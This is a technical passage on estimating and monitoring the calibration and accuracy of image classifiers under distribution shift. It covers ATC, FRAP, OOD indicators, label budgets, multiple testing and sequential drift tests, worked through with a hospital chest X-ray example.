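Garg and colleagues tried to estimate error rates without relying on calibrated confidences. Their method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), uses labelled images to choose a confidence threshold so that the share of predictions below it equals the error rate on those images. It then estimates the error rate on new images as the share of predictions below the same threshold.

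In the first table of X-rays in this reference, 191 of 1,000 predictions were wrong and 200 had a confidence below 0.70, so the threshold would be just under 0.70. If 300 of 1,000 X-rays at the fifth hospital have a confidence below the threshold, the estimated accuracy is 70%. Many predictions above the threshold may be wrong and many below it right, but the estimate is still correct if these two groups are the same size among the new images.

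Garg and colleagues tested ATC on image and text classifiers. The table gives the average error of the estimated accuracy, in percentage points, for DenseNet-121 image classifiers. All columns except the first use temperature scaling fitted on the original images. Nonliving-26 sorts photographs of objects into 26 broad classes. The last Nonliving-26 row uses kinds of object within those classes that were missing from the training images.

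| Test images | Mean confidence, unscaled | Mean confidence | Difference of confidences | ATC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet, natural changes | 18.1 | 6.0 | 5.8 | 2.2 |
| ImageNet, corrupted | 24.6 | 8.5 | 7.9 | 2.5 |
| Satellite images (FMoW) | 33.5 | 12.8 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| Nonliving-26, known kinds | 26.4 | 16.1 | 15.6 | 10.2 |
| Nonliving-26, new kinds | 41.7 | 29.9 | 29.3 | 20.1 |

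The error of mean confidence on a set of images is the absolute value of the calibration gap, so the second column also shows that the scaled networks had overall gaps of 6 to 30 points on average. ATC's estimate can differ from mean confidence, so subtracting mean confidence from it can reveal a gap. With a typical error of 2 or 3 points, ATC could detect a gap of −0.20 but not reliably one of −0.02. On new kinds of object, an error of 20 points could even give the estimated gap the wrong sign.

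ATC is much less useful for a single cell. If all the confidences in a cell are close to 0.80, every prediction lies above the threshold of 0.70, and the estimated accuracy is 1.00 even if the true accuracy is 0.60. The same problem affects classes. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) compares one threshold for all classes with a separate threshold for each. In one set of class-level performance estimates on synthetically shifted CIFAR-10 images, separate thresholds cut the average error from 17.1 to 8.5 points.

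Garg and colleagues analyse a toy problem in which one feature always determines the class and another is only correlated with it, as a chest drain is with a collapsed lung. ATC estimates accuracy correctly no matter how much that correlation weakens, as long as the first feature's distribution within each class stays the same. It can overestimate accuracy if new images lie closer to the boundary between the classes.

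### Why the comparisons disagree

Kivimäki and colleagues found that mean confidence estimated accuracy better than ATC in their tests. They trained seven kinds of classifier, none of them neural networks, on synthetic data with two features. They then made difficult examples more common without changing the relation between input and label, and estimated accuracy in windows of 500 predictions, whereas earlier tests had mostly used thousands of images at a time. The table gives the average error of the estimates in percentage points, with confidences recalibrated on data from before the shift.

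| True boundary between classes | Mean confidence | Difference of confidences | ATC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight line | 1.3 | 1.6 | 4.9 |
| Circle | 4.2 | 4.3 | 12.6 |

Most of these classifiers stayed fairly well calibrated after the shift, which mean confidence needs in order to work, but Garg and colleagues' image networks mostly did not. Across models and degrees of shift, the error of mean confidence correlated with the calibration error at 0.98 or more, as expected if the two largely measure the same thing.

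The assumption can fail badly for logistic regression, which can only draw a straight boundary. On the circular problem, its calibration error was 0.1% before the shift. After the largest shift, which was purely a covariate shift, its accuracy had fallen from 80.1% to 51.8%, close to chance, and mean confidence was off by 26.8 points. A hospital therefore can't justify using mean confidence by citing a good calibration test at the home site.

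### Adding a second model

All of these estimators use the outputs of the model under test. In their 2026 work on CLIP's nearly uniform similarities, Li and colleagues add predictions from a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data. Their method, FRAP, has three steps:

1. Run CLIP on the new images and fit a temperature that brings its probabilities as close as possible to those of the tested model.
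2. Average the two models' probabilities for each image, giving more weight to the more confident model.
3. Multiply the tested model's probability for each class by the averaged probability, and add up the products. Then apply a threshold to this score, chosen on labelled images as in ATC.

Suppose the tested model gives an X-ray a probability of 0.80 for "diseased". If CLIP gives "diseased" 0.70, the score is 0.65. If CLIP instead gives "no finding" 0.70, the score is 0.54. The tested model's confidence is the same in both cases, so CLIP's disagreement adds information that this confidence alone does not provide.

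Over 18 sets of shifted images, FRAP's average error was 6.5 points, compared with 6.7 for the best existing method and 8.5 for ATC. FRAP had the lowest error on six sets. On newly collected CIFAR-10 photographs, its error was 2.1 points, compared with 12.0 for ATC. On handwritten digits, however, its error was 12.4 points, compared with 2.0 for difference of confidences.

Some of the improvement may not come from CLIP's knowledge. When Li and colleagues replaced CLIP with random probabilities, the average error was 8.1 points, still slightly below ATC's. The lowest average error, 5.7 points, came from another foundation model, SigLIP, with a fixed temperature instead of one fitted to the tested model. Fitting CLIP's temperature to an overconfident model can also pass on some of that overconfidence to CLIP.

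None of the 18 sets contained medical images, and a general foundation model may be unreliable on chest X-rays. If CLIP and the hospital's classifier both predict "no finding" on a new lung disease, their agreement raises the estimated accuracy when it should be lower. D3M's disagreement signal has the same weakness.

### Using an indicator before the labels arrive

An OOD score can show where confidence-based estimates have no support. Kivimäki and colleagues recommend monitoring the inputs alongside any such estimate, because a model can't be expected to give accurate confidences on kinds of input it has never encountered.

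Suppose 90% of the fifth hospital's X-rays fall into audited cells, and the old gaps combined with the new shares give −0.02 for that part. The other 10% have OOD scores beyond the audited range and a mean confidence of 0.80. Their accuracy could be anything from 0 to 1, so their gap lies between −0.80 and +0.20. The hospital's overall gap is then between

$$0.9 \times (-0.02) + 0.1 \times (-0.80) = -0.098 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.9 \times (-0.02) + 0.1 \times 0.20 = +0.002,$$

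as long as the old gaps still hold in the audited cells. This range is more honest than a single number, and it shows which labels would help most. The unaudited tenth adds 0.10 to the width of the range. With 50 random labels from it, the 95% interval for its accuracy would be at most about 0.28 wide, and its contribution would shrink to less than 0.03.

A drift signal can rank weeks by how urgently they need labelling, but a low rank is not evidence of good calibration. In the simplified task, X-rays with a shadow look like those at the home hospital even if their calibration gap has gone from 0 to −0.50, so a few randomly chosen X-rays still need to be labelled in weeks with low drift.

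Between audits, the analysts can keep using a measured gap as long as they have reason to think that accuracy and confidence within each cell haven't changed. Much of that reasoning depends on information the images don't contain, such as whether the hospital has updated the scanner software, recalibrated the classifier, revised its reading rules or started screening healthy people.

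## How to test whether an indicator finds real miscalibration

Suppose the hospital group's audit suggests that, among X-rays with a confidence of about 0.80, the model is overconfident by 0.08 on those with high OOD scores. Before the group changes how radiologists use the classifier, the analysts need to rule out that the gap comes from differences in confidence, chance, a convenient choice of cut-points or one unusual hospital. The audit labels should come from radiologists who haven't seen the model's answer, because those who have may tend to agree with it.

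### Comparing images with the same confidence

An OOD score can seem to find miscalibration when it has only found low confidence. The matched comparison that Xiong and colleagues used on 504 classifiers guards against this error, and the hospital group could adapt it:

1. Pair each unfamiliar X-ray with a familiar one that got the same answer from the model and whose confidence is within 0.01.
2. Use each X-ray only once, and no more than one per patient, so that the pairs are independent.
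3. Count the pairs in which the model was right on one X-ray and wrong on the other.

Requiring the same answer matters because a model can be overconfident when it answers "diseased" and underconfident when it answers "no finding". Without this requirement, if the model answered "diseased" more often on unfamiliar X-rays, a difference between the classes could look like an effect of unfamiliarity. The confidence limit also needs to be narrow, because even the differences of up to 0.05 that Xiong and colleagues allowed could leave the model slightly more confident on the familiar images on average. Comparing calibration gaps instead of accuracies corrects for most of that difference.

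With 1,000 pairs and accuracies of 0.88 and 0.72, the model would be right on only the familiar X-ray in about 246 pairs and on only the unfamiliar one in about 86. If unfamiliarity made no difference, those 332 pairs would split into roughly 166 each, and even a 184-to-148 split would be unusual. The analysts can repeat the comparison with pairs from the same scanner to see whether the OOD score adds information once the scanner is known.

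Matching discards every X-ray without a partner. A correctness model uses all the labels. It predicts whether the classifier's answer is right from the confidence $\hat p$ and the OOD score $s$:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{right})}{1-P(\text{right})} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p} + \beta_2\, s.$$

If the classifier is perfectly calibrated at every value of the score, then $\beta_0 = 0$, $\beta_1 = 1$ and $\beta_2 = 0$. The analysts fit this model and a second version without the last term on half of the audit sample, then compare their Brier scores on the other half. In the audit of 3,000 X-rays, adding the OOD score would lower the Brier score from 0.160 to about 0.156. The drop is small even with gaps of 0.08 because most of the Brier score comes from the unpredictability of single answers, which no indicator can remove. It is better to report the gaps alongside the Brier scores.

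The formula also assumes that the log-odds of a right answer change steadily with the score. If the model were overconfident on both the most and the least familiar X-rays, $\beta_2$ could be close to zero. Using a separate term for each range of the score avoids this.

As a control, the analysts shuffle the OOD scores among X-rays with nearly the same confidence, refit the correctness model and record how much the Brier score improves. They do this 999 times. If 20 of the shuffles improve the Brier score at least as much as the real scores do, the p-value is 21/1,000, or 0.021. Shuffling within narrow ranges of confidence preserves the relation between score and confidence and removes only the information the score adds about correctness beyond confidence.

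For a drift signal, the analysts have to shuffle whole weeks, because every X-ray in a week has the same value. If the signal flagged two of eight weeks, there are only 28 ways to choose the two, so the p-value can't be lower than 1/28, or about 0.036, even if each week contains thousands of labelled X-rays.

### How many labels a gap needs

With 50 labels and an accuracy near 0.72, the 95% interval for accuracy extends about 0.12 in each direction. A measured gap of −0.08 could then be anything from −0.20 to +0.04. To get the half-width $h$ down to 0.04, the group needs

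$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.72 \times 0.28}{h^2} \approx 484$$

labels in that cell. Halving the half-width again would take four times as many.

The group needs fewer labels if it only wants to know whether the gap exists. A two-sided test at the 5% level detects a true gap of −0.08 about three times in ten with 50 labels and about eight times in ten with 210. Either way, a grid of five confidence ranges and three score ranges needs many labels. At 484 per cell, its 15 cells would take 7,260.

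Chance errors in the signed gap average out over many audits, but those in ECE don't, because it uses absolute values. As *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) explains, the usual estimate comes out above zero on a finite sample even when the true binned error is zero. For predictions with a confidence of 0.80, the average absolute gap produced by chance alone is about $0.32/\sqrt n$:

| Labels in the cell | Half-width of the 95% interval (accuracy 0.72) | Average absolute gap if perfectly calibrated (confidence 0.80) |
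| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.070 |
| 50 | 0.12 | 0.045 |
| 200 | 0.06 | 0.023 |
| 484 | 0.04 | 0.015 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.010 |

This bias can create the pattern the analysts are looking for. If the audit has 1,000 familiar X-rays and 50 unfamiliar ones, a perfectly calibrated model will tend to show a calibration error of 0.010 on the familiar X-rays and 0.045 on the unfamiliar ones. Splitting the 50 unfamiliar X-rays into ten bins of five raises their error to about 0.13. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) warns that tests based on the uncorrected estimate reject well-calibrated models too often. According to *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020), the bias can also lead developers to choose the wrong model.

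One remedy is to subtract an estimate of the noise. For the squared gap in a cell, the corrected estimate is

$$(\mathrm{acc} - \mathrm{conf})^2 - \frac{\mathrm{acc}\,(1-\mathrm{acc})}{n-1}.$$

With 50 labels, an accuracy of 0.72 and a confidence of 0.80, the squared gap minus the expected contribution from noise is $0.0064 - 0.0041 = 0.0023$, so noise is expected to account for nearly two thirds of the squared gap. The result can be negative, which means the measured gap is smaller than chance would typically produce.

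A corrected estimate of calibration error can't replace a calibration test. *T-Cal* (2022) compared corrected errors with test results for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet classifiers and found no clear relation between them. The hospital group should therefore report the signed gap, its interval and the number of labels for each cell.

Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring multi-calibration*, build the noise level into the comparison between groups. They divide each group's miscalibration by the standard deviation it would have if the model were perfectly calibrated,

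$$\sigma_k = \frac{\sqrt{\sum_i W_i^2\,\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)}}{\sum_i W_i},$$

where $W_i$ is the sampling weight of image $i$. With equal weights, a cell of 50 X-rays at a confidence of 0.80 has $\sigma = 0.057$, so a gap of −0.08 is 1.4 standard deviations from zero. A cell of 1,000 has $\sigma = 0.013$, and a gap of only −0.03 is 2.4 standard deviations from zero. Sorting by raw gap would put the smaller cell first, although the evidence is stronger for the larger one. In Guy and colleagues' experiments, leaving out this division made the metric noisy.

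Their metric sorts a group's predictions by confidence, adds up the residuals in that order, and takes the difference between the highest and lowest points of the running total. It needs no bins, and it can detect a group that is underconfident at low confidence and overconfident at high confidence, where the two errors may cancel in the simple gap. However, it doesn't give the direction of the error. Dividing by the noise also favours large groups, so a rare group with an uncertain gap of −0.20 may rank low even though it most needs more labels.

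### Labelling rare cells more heavily

Suppose the group reads 50,000 X-rays in a quarter, and 1,000 of them (2%) have high OOD scores. A simple random sample of 1,000 X-rays would contain about 20 with high scores. The group could instead draw 500 at random from the 1,000 high-scoring X-rays and 500 from the other 49,000. Each labelled high-scoring X-ray then represents 2 X-rays, and each of the other labelled X-rays represents 98.

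Each sample was random within its group, so the gap within either group needs no weights, but any figure that combines the groups does. If the gap is −0.08 on unfamiliar X-rays and 0 on the rest, the unweighted audit gives an overall gap of −0.04. The correct figure is $0.02 \times (-0.08) = -0.0016$, so the unweighted figure is 25 times too large. The gap for one scanner also needs weights if its X-rays fall into both groups.

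Oversampling makes the overall figure less precise. The effective number of labels is

$$\frac{(\sum_i W_i)^2}{\sum_i W_i^2} = \frac{50{,}000^2}{500\times 2^2 + 500 \times 98^2} \approx 520,$$

so the overall gap is about as precise as it would be with 520 ordinary random labels. The group gives up nearly half of its labels for that purpose, but has 25 times as many where it suspects a problem.

### When many cells get tested

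If the model is perfectly calibrated and the analysts test 15 independent cells at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false finding is $1 - 0.95^{15}$, or 54%. For ten tests, the chance is about 40%, an example from *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2026), a guide to testing the calibration of numerical forecasts.

The Bonferroni correction tests each of the 15 cells at $0.05/15$, about 0.0033. With 484 labels in a cell, this increases the confidence interval's half-width from 0.04 to 0.06, and getting back to 0.04 would take about 1,085 labels. The Holm procedure is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with $0.05/15$, the next with $0.05/14$ and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Valentin notes that Bonferroni wastes power when tests share most of their data, but wastes very little when each bin contains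 different samples, as is the case for cells that don't overlap.

A correction for multiple comparisons only works if it accounts for every comparison the analysts made. If they tried five OOD scores at three cut-points in four hospitals, they made 60 comparisons, even if they report only the best one. They should therefore write down the score, the cut-points and the list of contexts in advance.

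Searching also exaggerates the size of the gap. If 15 perfectly calibrated cells each have 50 labels and a confidence of 0.80, the worst cell will appear overconfident by about 0.10 on average, because it was picked as the worst of 15. On new labels, the same cell's average gap would be zero. The best protection is to choose one cell from the first audit and test it on X-rays from a later period. This single test needs no correction for multiple testing, and the search doesn't inflate its estimate of the gap.

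If the gap disappears in the later period, the first result may have been noise, or the hospital may have changed something in between. The logged versions of the scanner software, the classifier and the calibration step can help distinguish these explanations.

Very large audits have the opposite problem, because a gap of −0.005 can be statistically significant but make no difference to a patient. Valentin suggests changing the usual test to reject a model only if the evidence shows that its overconfidence exceeds a tolerance, typically between 0.01 and 0.05. The unfamiliar cell with 484 labels has a measured gap of −0.08 and a one-sided 95% bound of about −0.05, so its overconfidence clearly exceeds a tolerance of 0.02.

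Small cells pass this rule too easily. With 50 labels and a tolerance of 0.02, a cell with a confidence of 0.80 fails only if fewer than 34 answers are right. A model whose true accuracy is 0.72 would still pass more than three quarters of the time, although its gap is four times the tolerance. The group should mark such a cell "not enough labels" unless its whole interval lies within the tolerance. Ignoring underconfidence also makes sense only if it is harmless. If a hospital sends every low-confidence X-ray to a specialist, an underconfident model wastes the specialist's time.

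### Leaving out whole conditions

A random split of the audit puts X-rays from every hospital into both halves. This split can show that the pattern isn't due to chance, but the indicator might still work only on scanners that the analysts have already measured. To check for that, analysts can predict each hospital's calibration gaps from those at the other three.

The predictions should be more accurate than a baseline that ignores the OOD score. Suppose that, among X-rays with the same confidence, the gaps at three hospitals are +0.08 for familiar X-rays, 0 for middle ones and −0.08 for unfamiliar ones, and the gaps at the fourth are +0.05, −0.03 and −0.12. The baseline would predict 0 for all three groups at the fourth hospital, with an average error of 0.067. Using the score cuts that to 0.033. If the fourth hospital's unfamiliar X-rays had a gap of +0.10 instead, using the score would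 give a larger average error than the baseline.

Holding out each of four hospitals in turn gives only four results, however many X-rays each hospital contributes. A useless indicator with an even chance of beating the baseline at each hospital would beat it at all four 1 time in 16, and at three or more nearly 1 time in 3. Success at three or four hospitals is therefore weak evidence that the indicator will work at a fifth. Holding out one camera or scanner at a time gives more results if the hospitals have many of them, but results from two scanners in the same hospital aren't independent, because the scanners share patients and radiologists.

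The analysts also need to know whether the classifier trained on images from the hospital they leave out. If it did, its features and confidences may be more reliable there than at a new site. The strictest test leaves the hospital out of training as well. Jaeger and colleagues did something similar with subclasses. They removed one randomly chosen CIFAR-100 class from each superclass during training, then tested the classifier on the removed classes, whose correct superclass was still a possible answer. The hospital group could likewise leave one disease out of training and label it "diseased" in the test. This takes a separate training run, and the resulting classifier differs slightly from the one in use.

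The easiest way to create a new condition is to corrupt images artificially. An audited X-ray's label still applies after blurring unless the blur destroys the evidence for the diagnosis, so analysts can compare the same image before and after. They should hold out whole types of corruption for testing, not just intermediate strengths.

Results on artificially corrupted images are weaker evidence than results on a real change in the data, because the tester chooses which image property to alter and by how much, while the patients, disease frequency and reading rules stay the same. Corruptions also rarely produce images that are unfamiliar to the model but easy to classify. Failure on corrupted images is a good reason to distrust an indicator, and an indicator that succeeds is worth testing on X-rays from another hospital.

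### Measuring false alarms, delay and useful alarms

A drift signal needs three further measurements. The first is its false-alarm rate, which is how often it raises an alarm when nothing relevant has changed. DataEval's example with the object detector includes one such check, in which a held-out set of 200 everyday photographs raised no alarm. But a drift detector that gave false alarms on one window in ten would pass that single check nine times out of ten. If 60 independent unchanged windows produce no alarm, the false-alarm rate is probably below 5%.

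Those windows should be real weeks from a stable period. Shuffling a year of X-rays and splitting it into 52 parts makes the parts more alike than real weeks, which differ in staffing, holidays and seasonal illness. A threshold set on shuffled data would probably cause too many alarms in use.

The second measurement is the delay between a change and the alarm. The analysts can insert X-rays from another hospital into the stream at a known point and count how many pass before the alarm. They should count missed changes separately, because a detector that catches only the most obvious changes can still have a short average delay.

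The third is the share of alarms that lead to a confirmed calibration gap, compared with the share of unflagged weeks that also have one. Suppose the detector flags 12 weeks in a year, and random audits confirm a gap in three of them, or 25%. If audits of 12 unflagged weeks also find a gap in three, there is no evidence that the alarms helped to find miscalibration.

### Why repeated looks need a sequential test

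An ordinary test with a 5% false-alarm rate keeps that rate only if the data are tested once. Independent daily tests on a stable model would have a 51% chance of producing at least one false alarm within two weeks, and would produce about 18 a year on average. If the same test is repeated as data accumulate, the chance of at least one false alarm grows more slowly but still rises toward 100%.

*When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) compares eight detectors on synthetic data with known changes. A neural network predicted a number and its uncertainty, and each detector used the true outcomes. In this table, the false-alarm rate is for 2,500 unchanged observations, and the delays are averages, measured in observations. PITMonitor is Farran's own method.

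| Detector | False alarms (%) | Delay, abrupt change | Delay, change that spreads in stages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PITMonitor | 3.8 | 77 | 1,919 |
| ADWIN | 0.9 | 27 | 115 |
| HDDM_A | 6.0 | 60 | 2,032 |
| DDM | 9.2 | 405 | 2,050 |

The other four detectors raised false alarms in more than 90% of runs. HDDM_A and DDM also detected the spreading change in only 53% and 22% of runs. All detectors except PITMonitor ran with default settings, so tuning might improve them. ADWIN did best in every column, but its low false-alarm rate was only observed in this test, while PITMonitor's has a mathematical limit of 5% however long it runs, provided calibration stays stable and the observations are independent. PITMonitor reacts to any change in calibration, including an improvement, but does not detect miscalibration that was present from the start and stays the same.

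The limit comes from e-values, which *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (2021) uses to test calibration over time. An e-value is a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. The hospital group can build one for the unfamiliar cell by betting that accuracy is $q = 0.72$ when the confidence is $\hat p = 0.80$. After each label, it multiplies a running total, which starts at 1, by

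$$e = \begin{cases} q/\hat p = 0.9 & \text{if the answer was right,} \\ (1-q)/(1-\hat p) = 1.4 & \text{if it was wrong.} \end{cases}$$

If the model is calibrated, the average factor is $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 1.4 = 1$, so the bet is fair. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the total ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%. The group can therefore check the total after every label and raise an alarm when it reaches 20, and the 5% limit on false alarms still holds.

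The alarm takes roughly 170 labels on average if the true accuracy is 0.72, and about 45 if it is 0.60. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that a more general method also has a shorter expected delay when the model's loss rises more. If accuracy is 0.78, the total tends to fall, so a gap of −0.02 will probably never cause an alarm.

This simple version is slow to detect miscalibration that begins after a long calibrated period. After 1,000 labels from a calibrated model, the total is typically far below one millionth. If accuracy then drops to 0.72, it takes more than 1,000 further labels to trigger the alarm. The group could restart the total every quarter and accept a new 5% risk of a false alarm each time. Farran's method instead combines totals that start at every possible time, which keeps the overall risk at or below 5% but requires stronger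 evidence for later starts.

*Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) explains that simple multiplication isn't valid in general when each outcome arrives several steps after its forecast. Inflation forecasts made in neighbouring months can all miss because of the same event. If errors on different patients are independent, a late label only postpones the alarm, but a faulty detector plate that spoils a week of X-rays would make their errors dependent.

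The choice of what to monitor also affects which miscalibration an indicator can find. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) monitors loan-risk models and takes each month's total count as given, so a change in the overall level doesn't trigger an alarm. It tests whether the predicted risks are too extreme or not extreme enough relative to each other. A similar monitor for X-ray models could miss a fall in accuracy that affected all confidences about equally.

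### Tracking a tolerated loss

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, designed a sequential test that works for any loss between 0 and 1. It computes an upper bound $U$ on the average loss before deployment and, after each new label, a lower bound $L_t$ on the average loss since deployment. The lower bound comes from a method that keeps it valid at all times at once. The test raises an alarm when

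$$L_t > U + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the tolerated increase.

Podkopaev and Ramdas use the Brier score as one of their losses, but it can rise because the new images are harder, even if confidence falls correctly with accuracy. To track overconfidence, the hospital group could use $\ell = (1 - r)/2$, where the residual $r$ is correctness minus confidence. This loss always lies between 0 and 1, and its average is $(1-g)/2$, where $g$ is the calibration gap. A fall in the gap from 0 to −0.08 raises the average from 0.50 to 0.54. Since a perfectly calibrated model has an average of 0.50, the group could also use the fixed threshold that Podkopaev and Ramdas allow. An alarm at $L_t > 0.51$ would correspond to a gap worse than −0.02.

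When the stream changes, the test is slow to detect a new problem because it tests the average gap since deployment. After 900 X-rays with no gap and 100 with a gap of −0.08, the average gap is only −0.008. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a separate test at each time point, which reacts sooner but no longer guarantees at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. The false alarm rate is then usually measured by the average time to a false alarm.

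*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) extends this test to use unlabelled images too. A second model provisionally labels all the images, and the true labels correct its bias. Suppose the second model agrees with the classifier on 85% of 5,000 unlabelled X-rays and 83% of 100 labelled ones, but the classifier is right on 76% of the labelled ones. The estimated accuracy is $0.85 + (0.76 - 0.83) = 0.78$. This estimate is unbiased even if the second model is poor, as long as both sets of X-rays come from the same stream. If the second model is good, the estimate is also more precise than one from the 100 labels alone.

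### Checking the effect of a correction

A confirmed gap doesn't guarantee that a correction will help. Suppose the group raises the temperature to about 1.47, which lowers a confidence of 0.80 to 0.72, and compares this with lowering confidence only in the unfamiliar cell:

| OOD score | Gap before | Gap after lowering every confidence | Gap after lowering unfamiliar ones only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
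| Low (familiar) | +0.08 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| Middle | 0 | +0.08 | 0 |
| High (unfamiliar) | −0.08 | 0 | 0 |

Both corrections fix the unfamiliar cell, but the first raises the average absolute gap from 0.053 to 0.080, while the second lowers it to 0.027. Both would pass a test that rejects only overconfidence. For numerical forecasts that fail such a test, Valentin recommends increasing the stated uncertainty uniformly until they pass, and accepts less precise forecasts for the sake of safety.

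The analysts can calculate these effects from existing audit labels, as long as those labels are separate from the ones that determined the correction.

The check should also include data from changed conditions. Xiong and colleagues fitted ProCal on text from one set of genres and applied it to others. When applied after isotonic regression, it raised ECE from 0.88% to 1.43% and PIECE, the measure it targets, from 2.46% to 2.61%. It lowered both when applied after most other methods. A team that checked only the original genres might have missed the increases after isotonic regression.

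If the OOD score is used to choose which X-rays to defer to radiologists, it should instead be compared with random deferral. Deferring the unfamiliar third of the audit raises accuracy on the rest from 0.80 to 0.84. Deferring a random third would leave it at 0.80, so the score has identified X-rays on which the model is less accurate. Whether patients benefit depends on how accurately radiologists read the deferred X-rays, which may be hard for them too, and on whether the extra 1,000 readings delay other work. Deferral also moves the model's overall gap on the remaining X-rays from 0 to +0.04 without changing any confidence, so the monthly report should keep showing the cells separately.

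Collecting more images and retraining takes longest to check, because the old OOD cut-points don't apply to the new model's features. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* proposes directing label collection and recalibration at the subgroups a test has identified. The group can do this and still hold a random part of the new labels out of training. It should then run the old and new models on the held-out X-rays, using the same cells for both. If it only compared the new model with last year's audit, a gap that shrank because the scanner was repaired would look like a benefit of retraining.
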